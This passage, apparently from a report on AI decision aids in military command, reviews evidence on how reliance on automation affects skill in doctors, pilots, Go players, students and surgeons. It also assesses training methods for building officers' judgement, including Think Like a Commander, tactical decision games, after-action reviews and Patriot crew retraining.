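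Nobody has reported whether participants in these trials judged better or worse on their own afterwards, though some of the experiments could have produced early evidence. In the Navy trial, the order varied, so some teams worked without the prototype after using it. The Air Force recorded how battle managers performed without software before they tried the tools, and could repeat that test with new problems at the end. A comparison crew that spent the same two weeks planning by hand would show how much of any improvement came from practice.

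A final problem without software might detect learning. Mucheberger said the experiment had got him thinking about space, naval and cyber equipment, and this test would show whether he now thought of a satellite unprompted. But two weeks would be too short to reveal much loss of skill.

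## How skill changes when people work or learn with machines

Researchers have tested how well doctors and pilots, whose work is easier to score than commanders', perform without the machines they normally use. Others have looked for never-skilling, in which beginners who rely on a machine don't learn to do the task themselves.

### Experienced doctors in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's large bowel to look for growths on its wall. The most important to find are adenomas, which can turn into cancer if left in place. AI programs can now analyse the video during the examination and mark anything that looks like a growth. Doctors judge the quality of their work by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

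*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) draws on the records of four Polish centres that installed an AI program for colonoscopy in late 2021. The program then switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months or so before the program arrived with those from the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations under the new arrangement. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years' experience on average.

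Before the program arrived, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 unaided examinations, or 22.4 per cent. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, or about a fifth.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, but the true fall could be small or very large. The standard error of a share p in n examinations is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which is about 1.6 points for each period. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, or 2.3 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 times that far in each direction, or 4.5 points, so the true fall probably lies between 1.6 and 10.5 points.

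This calculation treats every examination as independent, although each doctor performed many of them. Budzyń and colleagues also used a regression that adjusted for differences between doctors and for patients' age and sex. In that regression, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower after the program was introduced (confidence interval 11 to 47 per cent). The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, which suggests that the doctors were mostly missing smaller or earlier growths.

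### Other explanations for the fall

The researchers did not randomly assign centres to use the program, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the decline. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors with this much more work may search less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each search took.

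The patients changed as well. More of them were men and more had sedation, and Budzyń and colleagues point out that both changes would normally raise the detection rate. But the median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower it, and age matters more than sex. Patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of an adenoma that patients under 60 had. The regression adjusted for age only by dividing patients into these two groups.

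The examinations with AI are a further reason for caution. In the months after the program arrived, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, fewer than they had found without it in the autumn. In an earlier randomised trial, the same device had raised detection by about a fifth, so the rate with AI should have been about 34 per cent if neither the patients nor the doctors had changed. Perhaps the doctors had lost so much skill that the program could not make up for it. A simpler explanation is that something affected all examinations that winter, such as the heavier workload or patients with fewer adenomas to find. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also cautioned against blaming AI alone.

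The rate fell unevenly, from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent among the five women doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent among the 14 men. The two centres with the highest starting rates also had the largest falls. Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to be closer to average when measured again, may explain part of the difference between groups. It could not explain the overall fall, because the researchers had not picked these centres for their high rates.

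Budzyń and colleagues argue that they limited such problems by comparing periods only a few months apart, since the skills of doctors this experienced would not normally change so fast. In their reply to letters about the study, they say it was meant to generate hypotheses, and they call for rigorous trials. In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that the doctors had shifted their skill to other parts of the examination. A doctor who expects the program to spot growths might concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall or on deciding which growths matter. This is possible, but nobody measured whether the doctors had improved at anything else.

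Even if AI caused the whole fall in detection, the doctors may not have forgotten how to find adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who rely on such a system become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to work without it. A doctor could regain concentration in an afternoon, but rebuilding a forgotten skill would take much longer.

### Later studies of colonoscopy

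Norwegian researchers tested whether any loss of skill lasts after AI is removed. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three clinics through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. This measure needs no laboratory test but depends on the doctor's estimate of size. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

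The six experienced doctors found such a growth in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after they gave it up. The same calculation as for the Polish study puts the fall from the first figure to the last at 1.1 points, with an interval from a fall of 4.9 to a rise of 2.7. A lasting loss of six points is therefore unlikely, but a loss of three or four is possible. The program had not helped these doctors while they were using it, and they may have paid it little attention, in which case it was unlikely to weaken their skill.

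The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then scored 36.3 per cent without it. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the gains to last, but after adjusting for differences between patients, they found no sign that these doctors had gained or lost unaided skill. The last phase came on average 17 months after the first, so ordinary experience could have hidden some loss. A few of these doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase.

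The Polish researchers tested doctors on days without AI while they were still using it on other days, but the Norwegian researchers waited until the doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right if the loss of skill fades once people stop relying on the program.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese hospital for three years while half of its examination rooms had AI. It compared 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 similar ones without it. Doctors who already had high detection rates kept improving in the rooms without AI, and the others neither improved nor declined. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomed the result, notes that developers of the AI system were on the research team. Three years of practice could also have improved the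 doctors' skill without AI.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors in the Japanese study found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it. They suggest that the program distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's group answers that the numbers are small and that the patients probably differed in ways the matching missed. This dispute is about how well doctors work with the machine, not whether they lose skill, but it is a warning that a program can improve the usual measure of quality without improving quality itself.

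Gains in that usual measure can be real on a large scale. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at hospitals that received an AI device and fell slightly at the others. The researchers did not test how the doctors performed without the device. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

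### Pilots without the automation

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator at NASA. The pilots averaged 17,844 hours of flying. All had learned to fly by instruments alone, but only two still practised this, even occasionally, with the automation fully off. None still practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer.

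Casner and colleagues first tested the pilots' control of the aircraft while the flight computer still supplied the route. On the arrival, pilots using the autopilot missed four of 48 assigned speeds and one of 48 assigned altitudes. Flying by hand from the basic instruments, they missed seven speeds and five altitudes, and strayed off course once. The differences were not statistically significant, but 16 pilots are too few to rule out a modest decline.

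Casner and colleagues suspected that pilots missed some speeds and altitudes on the arrival because of the automatic engine control, or their understanding of it, when they used it without the autopilot. When pilots broke off a landing and climbed away by hand, they missed 14 of 64 speed assignments. The researchers thought this hurried phase of flight was more likely to overwhelm pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control.

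The researchers then took away the flight computer, so the pilots had to track their position and work out the next step themselves. All but one could tune a beacon correctly. But the pilots missed five of 32 altitude assignments by an average of 4,686 feet, compared with average errors of under 1,000 feet when the computer supplied the route. An error that large probably means that a pilot lost track of which altitude applied rather than flew unsteadily. Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures. The pilots had more frequent and serious problems with navigating and recognising failures than with hand-flying. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

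In a study by Casner and colleagues, an experimenter asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time on autopilot and 7 per cent of the time when they flew by the basic instruments. Pilots' performance on the thinking tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was on. The researchers concluded that pilots may keep their cognitive skills if they follow the automation closely enough.

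Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers, so the study cannot show how much skill the pilots had lost. But its pattern of results matches that of a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees had retained their control skills well, but their memory for procedures had deteriorated.

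Hand-flying skill can decline too. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. The comparison cannot separate the effect of automation from that of making fewer landings.

The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US airlines, issued *Flightpath Management* (2022), with recommended practices for flying by hand, managing automation and monitoring it. *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* (Werfelman, 2022) reports that the draft cited persistent weaknesses in how crews manage automation and suggested more opportunities to fly manually. The guidance shows that the regulator took the risk of lost skill seriously, but it does not measure any loss.

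There is similar evidence from office work. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues examined accountants who had relied on an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When the accountants lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go players improved after computer programs overtook them. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, and similar programs were soon available to anyone with a good computer.

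Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a strong program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have chosen. A smaller gap between the two meant a better decision. Decision quality had changed little for decades but rose after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and the quality of these new moves improved.

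All professionals gained access to the programs at about the same time, so the researchers had no comparison group. But such a sudden change after decades of little progress is hard to explain without the programs. Some of the improvement probably came from memorising the programs' opening moves, which the scoring method would reward. An earlier paper by Shin and two colleagues suggests that memorisation does not explain all of it. Players improved much more once they could study a program's analysis of the alternatives than when they could only watch its moves.

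Go has several features that make this kind of learning possible. Every game ends with a clear result, both players see the whole board, and the rules never change. The programs also play far better than any person, so they can evaluate each move reliably before the game ends. A player can check what would have happened after a different move and get a reliable answer within seconds.

No program can judge a commander's choices as reliably as Go programs judge moves, because developers have validated few combat models that go beyond physics. But software can calculate the answers to some planning questions, such as whether a battalion can cross in the time allowed, and an officer could learn from those answers as Go players learn from Go programs.

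Go players also benefit from a rule that bars them from consulting a program during official games. Programs have taken over the review of past games, but players still get practice at choosing moves on their own. A brigade's planning software, by contrast, takes over part of the choice, although an army could use it only for review in some exercises.

### Pupils and programmers

Beginners, unlike Go professionals, often can't tell good advice from bad. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), reports a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish secondary school. Over four 90-minute maths lessons, some classes practised with their books and notes, some with an ordinary chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4, and some with a tutor version of the same chatbot. Teachers had supplied the tutor version with the correct solutions and with hints about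 common mistakes, and it had instructions to help pupils step by step without giving them the answer. All the pupils then took an exam without books or computers.

During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those with only books and notes, and pupils with the tutor version scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than the books-and-notes group, and those who had used the tutor version scored about the same as that group. The tutor version's design therefore prevented the harm, but the large gain in practice scores did not lead to better exam results.

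Many pupils had asked the ordinary chatbot for the answers, and those who learned less did not realise it. GPT-4 also made many mistakes on the problems. Newer models make far fewer, which would raise practice scores further but would not help a pupil who copies the answers to learn.

Not every trial has found harm. *AI Meets the Classroom*, by Matthias Lehmann, Philipp Cornelius and Fabian Sting, found that language models had no overall effect on learning among students who were learning to program. Students who asked for explanations tended to understand more, while those who asked for solutions understood less. Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, found that physics students at Harvard learned more in less time from a carefully designed AI tutor than in a well-taught class. The students took the tests soon after each lesson, so the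 result does not show how much they remembered later.

Ordinary marks cannot replace such trials. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the same students scored much higher on assignments where AI was available than in supervised exams without it. But exams and assignments also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the gap does not show that AI harmed learning.

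In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked software engineers to complete a task with a programming library that was new to them. Everyone could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. Scientific American reports 52 participants, while *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports 64. The engineers who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others. They had not completed the task significantly faster.

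The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to check a machine's work. Engineers who had asked the assistant to explain ideas did much better than those who had handed it the whole task. Shen and Tamkin did not assign people to these ways of working, though, so the keener or more able engineers may have asked better questions. They did the research at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, so the result ran against the company's commercial interest. The quiz came straight after a single short task, so it cannot show whether the difference would last or engineers would catch up on their next project.

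### Trainee doctors and robotic surgery

Trainee doctors also find more adenomas with AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which pools randomised trials. Those trials measured what trainees found while using the program. The editorial that accompanied the study of veterans' hospitals warned that dependence on the program might create gaps in skill and hide them until the program is taken away. By contrast, a retrospective study by Orzeszko and colleagues (2025) found that trainees who used AI early in their training did better in later colonoscopies, though the trainees with and without AI may also have differed in other ways.

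Matthew Beane found a more serious problem in operating theatres. For *Shadow Learning* (2019), he spent two years observing surgery at five hospitals, then interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 leading teaching hospitals in the United States. In traditional open surgery, the senior surgeon needs the trainee's help. The trainee holds back tissue, then sews up, and over several years takes over more of the operation while the surgeon watches.

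In robotic surgery, the senior surgeon controls all the main instruments alone from a console. The robot makes no decisions, but it removes the need for the trainee's help. Trainees spent much of their time watching, and letting them take the controls risked a slower operation and a mistake. Only a minority became competent, and they did it by bending the rules. They specialised in robotic surgery before finishing their general training, rehearsed with simulators and videos, and took on operations near the limit of their ability with little supervision.

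Beane's account is good evidence of how never-skilling can happen, although he did not measure surgical results and the trainees who broke the rules may already have been the most determined. Nobody intended to stop teaching, and the experts remained as skilled as ever. The trainees lost their practice because the experts no longer needed their help. The training system had relied on trainees learning by helping, and hospitals kept certifying them as qualified, though many had little practice.

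### How far the findings apply to command

Searching for adenomas closely resembles one headquarters job, looking for vehicles in drone footage. Analysts see thousands of similar images with a program that marks suspicious objects, so they could lose concentration as the Polish doctors may have. The colonoscopy studies are much weaker evidence about the commander, who chooses a crossing site only a few times and has hours to discuss it.

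The timing of the Polish tests is closer to wartime conditions than that of the Norwegian ones. If jamming cuts off a brigade's software, the staff must work without it that night, when they rely on it most and before old habits can return. The doctors knew when the program was off, but a staff whose connection had only partly failed might keep assuming that empty areas of the map contained no enemies.

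The pilots' trouble with navigation is the closest match to a commander's judgement, because a commander also has to keep track of where everyone is and what should happen next. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in one respect, since the researchers had told the second pilot not to offer advice or point out mistakes. A commander's staff can do both, provided they have kept track of the situation themselves. In other respects the danger may be greater for commanders. The pilots in the simulator knew the procedures and flew nearly every week, while an officer may go years without planning an opposed crossing. Commanders must also judge an enemy who reacts, which no pilot in the experiment had to do. Casner's results cannot show whether that kind of judgement fades as the ability to keep track of a route does.

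Trials with pupils and programmers apply most directly to lieutenants and captains learning the parts of staff work that have right answers, such as calculating crossing rates. A tool that gives them the answer could leave them less able to find errors in someone else's figures. It is harder to use a tutor like the one in the Turkish school to teach officers to choose between two sound plans, because that tutor worked from solutions teachers had written in advance. An instructor could list common mistakes in choosing a crossing site, but could not write down the correct choice when the enemy could act in several ways.

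Beane's findings apply wherever software lets one experienced planner do work that used to require several junior officers. Unlike operating theatres, headquarters have some protection because they run day and night and need enough trained people to fill every shift. They can also teach more safely, because a colonel in an exercise can let a captain plan a crossing by hand and get it wrong, while a surgeon who hands over the controls puts a patient at risk.

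## Training that builds and maintains judgement

Officers can practise judgement and fail in exercises, where a bad plan kills nobody. Armies mostly use large, realistic exercises for this, following the US Army's maxim "train as you fight". In *Adaptive Thinking Training For Tactical Leaders*, Lussier and Shadrick of the Army Research Institute doubt that such exercises produce many experts. They point out that take-offs and landings take up a small part of an ordinary flight but a large part of a good simulator session. In a mock battle, a commander rarely meets any one kind of difficult moment, avoids known weaknesses, and hears criticism too late to try again.

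Their alternative applied deliberate practice to thinking. They had studied the training manuals of Soviet chess schools, which became public after the Soviet Union broke up. Players elsewhere had learned why one move was better than another. Soviet students learned this too, but they also repeated exercises based on grandmasters' thinking habits until they followed those habits without effort.

### Think Like a Commander

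The Army Research Institute's Think Like a Commander programme trains officers to respond when events depart from the plan. It is based on eight themes drawn from interviews and research with expert tacticians. Under these themes, commanders learn to keep sight of the mission and what their superiors want to achieve, treat the enemy as a thinking opponent, consider the terrain, use every available asset, consider timing, see the big picture, visualise how the battle will unfold, and stay flexible by planning for contingencies.

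Lussier and Shadrick chose the themes partly because officers already know them and still neglect them in exercises, especially intense ones. An officer who hears what the enemy has done can usually work out the reason, but may never ask about it while running a battle. Novices in particular think mostly about their own forces and little about the enemy's, as beginners at chess do.

A session starts with a two- to four-minute film that presents a tactical problem. Each student then lists what a commander should consider before deciding. The instructor leads a discussion in which students defend their points, and afterwards they compare their own lists with one that expert tacticians wrote for that scenario. They also score the class as a whole, so that nobody mistakes the group's good ideas for their own. The software breaks down each student's score by theme, so a captain who found only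 a quarter of the experts' points about the enemy can see what to work on next time.

*Assessment of the Think Like a Commander Training Program* (Shadrick and Lussier, 2004) describes the first trial, held in 2002 with 24 captains at the Army's armour school at Fort Knox. The captains worked through seven scenarios, writing a list for each. The time allowed fell in steps from 15 minutes for the first list to three for the last. They found an average of 6.21 of about 16 expert points (39 per cent) on the first scenario and 10.33 (65 per cent) on the last.

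The captains had marked their own work, so an expert checked their answers and confirmed between 82 and 93 per cent of the points they had claimed, depending on the scenario. The improvement remained after this check. But everyone did the scenarios in the same order, so the later ones may have been easier, although experts judged them about equally hard. No group did the seven scenarios without coaching, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the coaching from the effect of getting used to the task.

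### Captains who outscored lieutenant colonels

To find out what a good score was, the researchers gave three of the scenarios to 143 officers at nine Army posts who had not had the training. Shadrick, Lussier and Fultz (2007), in *Accelerating the Development of Adaptive Performance*, report that lieutenants found 31 per cent of the expert points, captains 39, majors 38 and lieutenant colonels 39. The lieutenant colonels averaged almost 21 years of service and the captains nine, but their scores did not differ significantly. Officers who had been to Iraq or Afghanistan found 40 per cent and the others 33.

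After training, the captains scored well above all these groups, though none of them had been to either country. In his doctoral dissertation, *Accelerating the Development of Adaptive Thinking in United States Army Captains*, Shadrick (2006) found that they scored significantly higher than the lieutenant colonels. Shadrick and colleagues concluded that deliberate training can teach this skill better than long experience, including experience of war.

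The comparison favoured the captains in several ways. They worked on different scenarios, had coaching after each one, and could look at the eight themes whenever they liked. The other officers received a blank sheet and no hint of what would count as a good answer. Anyone who knows the eight headings will try to write something under each, which would itself raise the score. On their first scenario, after an introduction to the themes but before any coaching on a scenario, the captains already averaged 39 per cent, the same as the lieutenant colonels.

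Getting used to the format probably doesn't explain all of the captains' improvement. The expert points differed from one scenario to the next, so the captains could not memorise them. The expert checker could not confirm up to 18 per cent of answers, but reducing the captains' final score by that proportion still leaves it at about 53 per cent. Officers with war experience also scored higher than those without it, though none of the 143 had practised the test, which suggests that it measures something useful. However, this advantage did not appear among lieutenants, and the officers who went to war may have differed from the others beforehand.

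Even so, officers in the test only had to list things to consider, not make the harder choice of what to do. Shadrick and colleagues explicitly do not claim that captains can command like lieutenant colonels, and Shadrick and Lussier acknowledge that nobody had checked whether the skill carried over to a full exercise. They also thought seven short sessions were too few to form even weak habits. To test whether the skill carries over, instructors would have to run trained and untrained captains through the same simulated battle and have judges score their orders without knowing who had taken the course.

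### A tactical decision game, from problem to critique

In a tactical decision game, trainees have to choose a solution to a short written or map problem under time pressure and then defend it. The Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke set such problems when he visited military academies in the nineteenth century. Here is an invented example for a captain who commands a company of tanks and infantry.

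> It is 05:45. Your company is 4 kilometres from a bridge that you must capture intact by 07:00 so that the brigade can cross. Headquarters expected about 30 defenders. Your scouts report an empty bridge, three enemy trucks driving away on the far side, and villagers walking towards you carrying bags. The planning software marks both banks as clear and recommends driving straight across. You have three minutes to give your orders.

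Many trainees will order the company across the bridge at full speed because it is the objective, nobody is defending it, and the enemy might come back. An instructor would first ask why a retreating enemy left it standing. The defenders may have had no time to destroy it, or they may have laid explosives and be waiting until half the company is across. The software's map shows that the banks are empty, but not whether there are explosives under the bridge. The villagers might know, but these trainees' plans don't include asking them.

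A more careful trainee might put tanks where they can fire across the river, send engineers forward on foot under cover of smoke to look for explosives, and ask the villagers what they saw. Another trainee could object that this wastes the best chance the company will get. The group can partly settle this with arithmetic. At 20 kilometres an hour, the company reaches the bridge in 12 minutes, at about 06:00. That is an hour before the deadline, which leaves plenty of time for a 20-minute search. The first trainee had confused the three minutes allowed for the game with the time available in the battle.

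Officers cannot calculate whether an enemy watching the bridge would blow it up as soon as engineers appeared. One officer might accept that risk, while another might rush a single platoon across on foot, putting 30 soldiers in danger instead of 120. The instructor can then add new information, for example that the brigade's other crossing has failed, and ask who would now change their orders and why.

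Instructors usually judge such games by discussion alone. Adam Biggs, a US Navy researcher, and Evan Anderson argue in Marine Corps University Press's *International Perspectives on Military Education* (2025) that this makes the games hard to standardise and leaves beginners to guess the general lesson from one solution. They propose five ways of scoring, in order: illustration, a checklist, matching against experts, questions about the trainee's reasoning, and debate among experts. In the bridge game, a checklist would record whether the orders dealt with explosives, the villagers and a fallback plan. A question about reasoning would be, "What would have made you stop?" Biggs and Anderson reviewed existing work and did not run a trial, so the value of the sequence is still a hypothesis.

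*Training Platoon Leader Adaptive Thinking Skills in a Classroom Setting* (Pleban, Vaughn and colleagues, 2011) tested whether similar exercises work better with a lecture on the principles that link them. Newly trained infantry lieutenants planned an attack, adjusted the plan twice as orders changed, and then planned a very different mission, all within eight hours. Only one group heard the lecture. It made no significant difference to the plans, and the lieutenants who missed it were generally more positive about the day.

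With only ten lieutenants in the comparison group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain. Because both groups did all the exercises, it also tested only the effect of the lecture. The result does fit Lussier and Shadrick's view that officers lack practice in using what they know more than they lack knowledge. Pleban and colleagues mostly blamed the shortage of time. They thought that one day was too short and that the lieutenants waited too long for their first feedback.

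### Reviewing decisions and comparing them with experts'

The evidence is much stronger for after-action reviews, in which a team discusses what it meant to do, what happened and why. In 2013 Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli pooled 46 groups of people from earlier studies and found that reviews improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who had a review did better than about 75 per cent of those who had none. Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur pooled 61 studies in 2021 and found an average effect of 0.79 standard deviations.

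Shmuel Ellis and Inbar Davidi (2005) studied Israeli troops on navigation exercises and found that those who reviewed both their successes and their failures improved more than those who reviewed only their failures. Reviewing successes matters for commanders because a plan may succeed by luck, and a team that discusses only its defeats is unlikely to notice.

A review is only as good as its information about what happened. After a navigation exercise, everyone can see whether the soldiers reached the right place. A staff that reviews a simulated river crossing still doesn't learn how the crossing would have gone at the site it rejected, so the pooled figures probably overstate how much reviews can improve a commander's judgement of an enemy.

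ShadowBox uses experts' reasoning to fill that gap. Neil Hintze, a New York fire officer, devised the method, and Gary Klein developed it further. Trainees read a scenario that stops at several points. At each stop, they rank a few options, such as what to do first or which information to seek, and write down their reasons. They then see how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why. The experts do not need to be present, so one panel's answers can be used in many classes.

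Klein and Joseph Borders reported in 2016 that service members trained with ShadowBox matched the experts' rankings of options more closely than an untrained group did. Klein's company sells ShadowBox, so he has a commercial interest in the result, and independent researchers should repeat the study. The scenarios were about how troops deal with civilians, which differs from planning a battle. As with Think Like a Commander, the test also closely resembled the training.

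A deeper limitation of these methods is that they reward agreement with experts. When Kahneman and Klein's two conditions are not met, as in predicting an enemy government's next move, the expert panel may judge no better than the trainee.

### Retraining Patriot crews

US Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, which led to a more ambitious attempt at reform. The Army's board of inquiry considered the system too lethal for people with so little training. John Hawley, who had warned about Patriot's automation, then worked with Anna Mares on a guide for the officers who run units' training. The guide, *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007), distinguishes routine expertise from adaptive expertise.

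Crews with routine expertise handle normal situations reliably, while crews with adaptive expertise also notice when a situation is no longer normal and switch from following procedure to solving a problem. Hawley and Mares want crews to master the basics first, then face confusing scenarios that contain surprises, with expert criticism immediately afterwards. They warn against simply replaying the accidents of 2003, since the next surprise will be different. They also say that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognise it and play to win.

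Hawley and Mares's example of good practice was a battalion that expected new soldiers to pass the basic stage within 90 days, serve on a qualified crew within 180, and finish the advanced stage within 270. They liked the structure but thought the schedule far too quick. Some people in the Patriot community described the Army's 180-day standard as a learner's permit. Israel took at least 31 months to certify an officer for the equivalent Patriot post, and US air traffic controllers needed 28 to 40 months.

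A crew can be certified without being competent. Hawley and Mares saw a Patriot unit train on new software in 2005 and 2006 and complete its scheduled events without reaching the required performance. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) lists preparing crews for unreliable automation among six then unsolved problems, and adds that automation often makes this preparation harder.

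The Army Research Institute later built a computer course on these lines. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes five modules that present an air battle as a series of still radar pictures. Trainees rank their three most urgent actions and mark the facts behind their choices. The scenarios are unclassified and are set in a fictional war in the south-eastern United States. As the modules get harder, the software gives less feedback, and in the last three a bad choice causes worse problems later.

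The scoring shows what "thinking like an expert" means in practice. The software gives each option a number for its rank, with 4 for any option left out, and adds up the squared differences from the experts' ranks:

D = (u₁ − e₁)² + (u₂ − e₂)² + … 

Here u is the trainee's rank for an option and e the experts'. In one example with five options, the worst possible score is 26. A trainee who picks the same three actions as the experts but swaps the first and third scores 2² + 2² = 8, or 31 per cent of the worst score. The software classes this answer as "related" to the experts'. A trainee whose first choice is an option the experts left out, and who leaves out the experts' top two, scores 24 and is classed as "dissimilar".

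Graves and colleagues tested the course with 20 soldiers from an air defence brigade, who took a little over two hours on average to complete it. Afterwards, the soldiers rated both their current skills and their skills before the course. Their ratings rose in all 11 areas, and the rise was statistically significant in six, including setting priorities for targets and anticipating what an aircraft intends. The rise was not statistically significant for dealing with aircraft that the system has wrongly classified, the error behind the 2003 accidents.

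These ratings are weak evidence. People who have just spent two hours on a course tend to believe they learned something, and there was no comparison group and no separate test afterwards. The soldiers' scores fell from 76 per cent in the first module to 48 in the last because the problems got harder, so the scores cannot show learning either. Some soldiers argued with the experts' answers, and two were visibly frustrated, particularly over how urgent a swarm of attacking drones was. Graves and colleagues suggest an instructor could turn such disagreements into useful discussion, and recommend spreading the course over several sessions to make time for it.

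### Practising with AI and without it

Patriot crews had to learn to doubt a machine that was usually right, and a brigade staff using planning software must learn the same. One proposal is that people should decide before they see the machine's advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested it with 199 people, who chose which ingredients to swap to lower the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to choose first, some had to wait for the AI's advice, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than a display that gave the advice with an explanation, though participants liked the most effective designs least.

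Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional opinion before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They also found the AI less useful, and were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording an opinion first did not take them any longer.

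So deciding first guards against automation bias partly by making people more stubborn, which leads them to reject some good advice. That is a serious drawback if the software is much better than the staff, as the best planning tool was in the US Air Force's third experiment. It matters less in training, where the purpose is for officers to make their own attempt. Nobody appears to have compared deciding before and after seeing the advice in a military staff. The West Point cadets always answered before they saw the advice, so that experiment could not show what difference deciding first made.

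A staff could also need more time than a radiologist, who can form a view of an X-ray in seconds or minutes, because a full plan takes hours. In a quicker version, the commander would write down only the preferred crossing site, the main reason for it and the fact most likely to change that choice, which takes about five minutes. These notes would also record what the commander would have decided alone, which Maven's logs do not.

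Another method is to plant errors in the machine's advice during training. In a laboratory experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008), 24 people ran a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen a few wrong diagnoses in training later checked the software's advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could be wrong. But this did not always stop them from following a wrong diagnosis.

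Trainers would have to choose the rate of planted errors carefully. If the software is right 97 per cent of the time and a staff sees 100 of its recommendations in a year of exercises, the staff will meet about three real errors, too few to learn much from. If trainers plant ten more, the staff gets practice at finding errors but may come to distrust a good tool. Trainers could reduce this risk by revealing the planted errors in the review and stating how often the tool fails in normal use. Hawley and Mares describe the goal as a path between blind faith and wholesale mistrust. No trial with a brigade staff has shown which rate comes closest to that goal.

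The most obvious way for commanders to keep their unaided skill is to plan regularly without AI, and US aviation guidance already recommends the equivalent for pilots. In 1998 Winfred Arthur and three colleagues pooled studies of skill loss and found that after more than a year without practice, people's performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations on average, with larger losses on cognitive tasks than on physical ones. Most of the tasks were simple and recently learned, so experienced planners may lose less. The figures still suggest that one exercise a year without the software is too few, but no army has published a trial that shows how many are enough.

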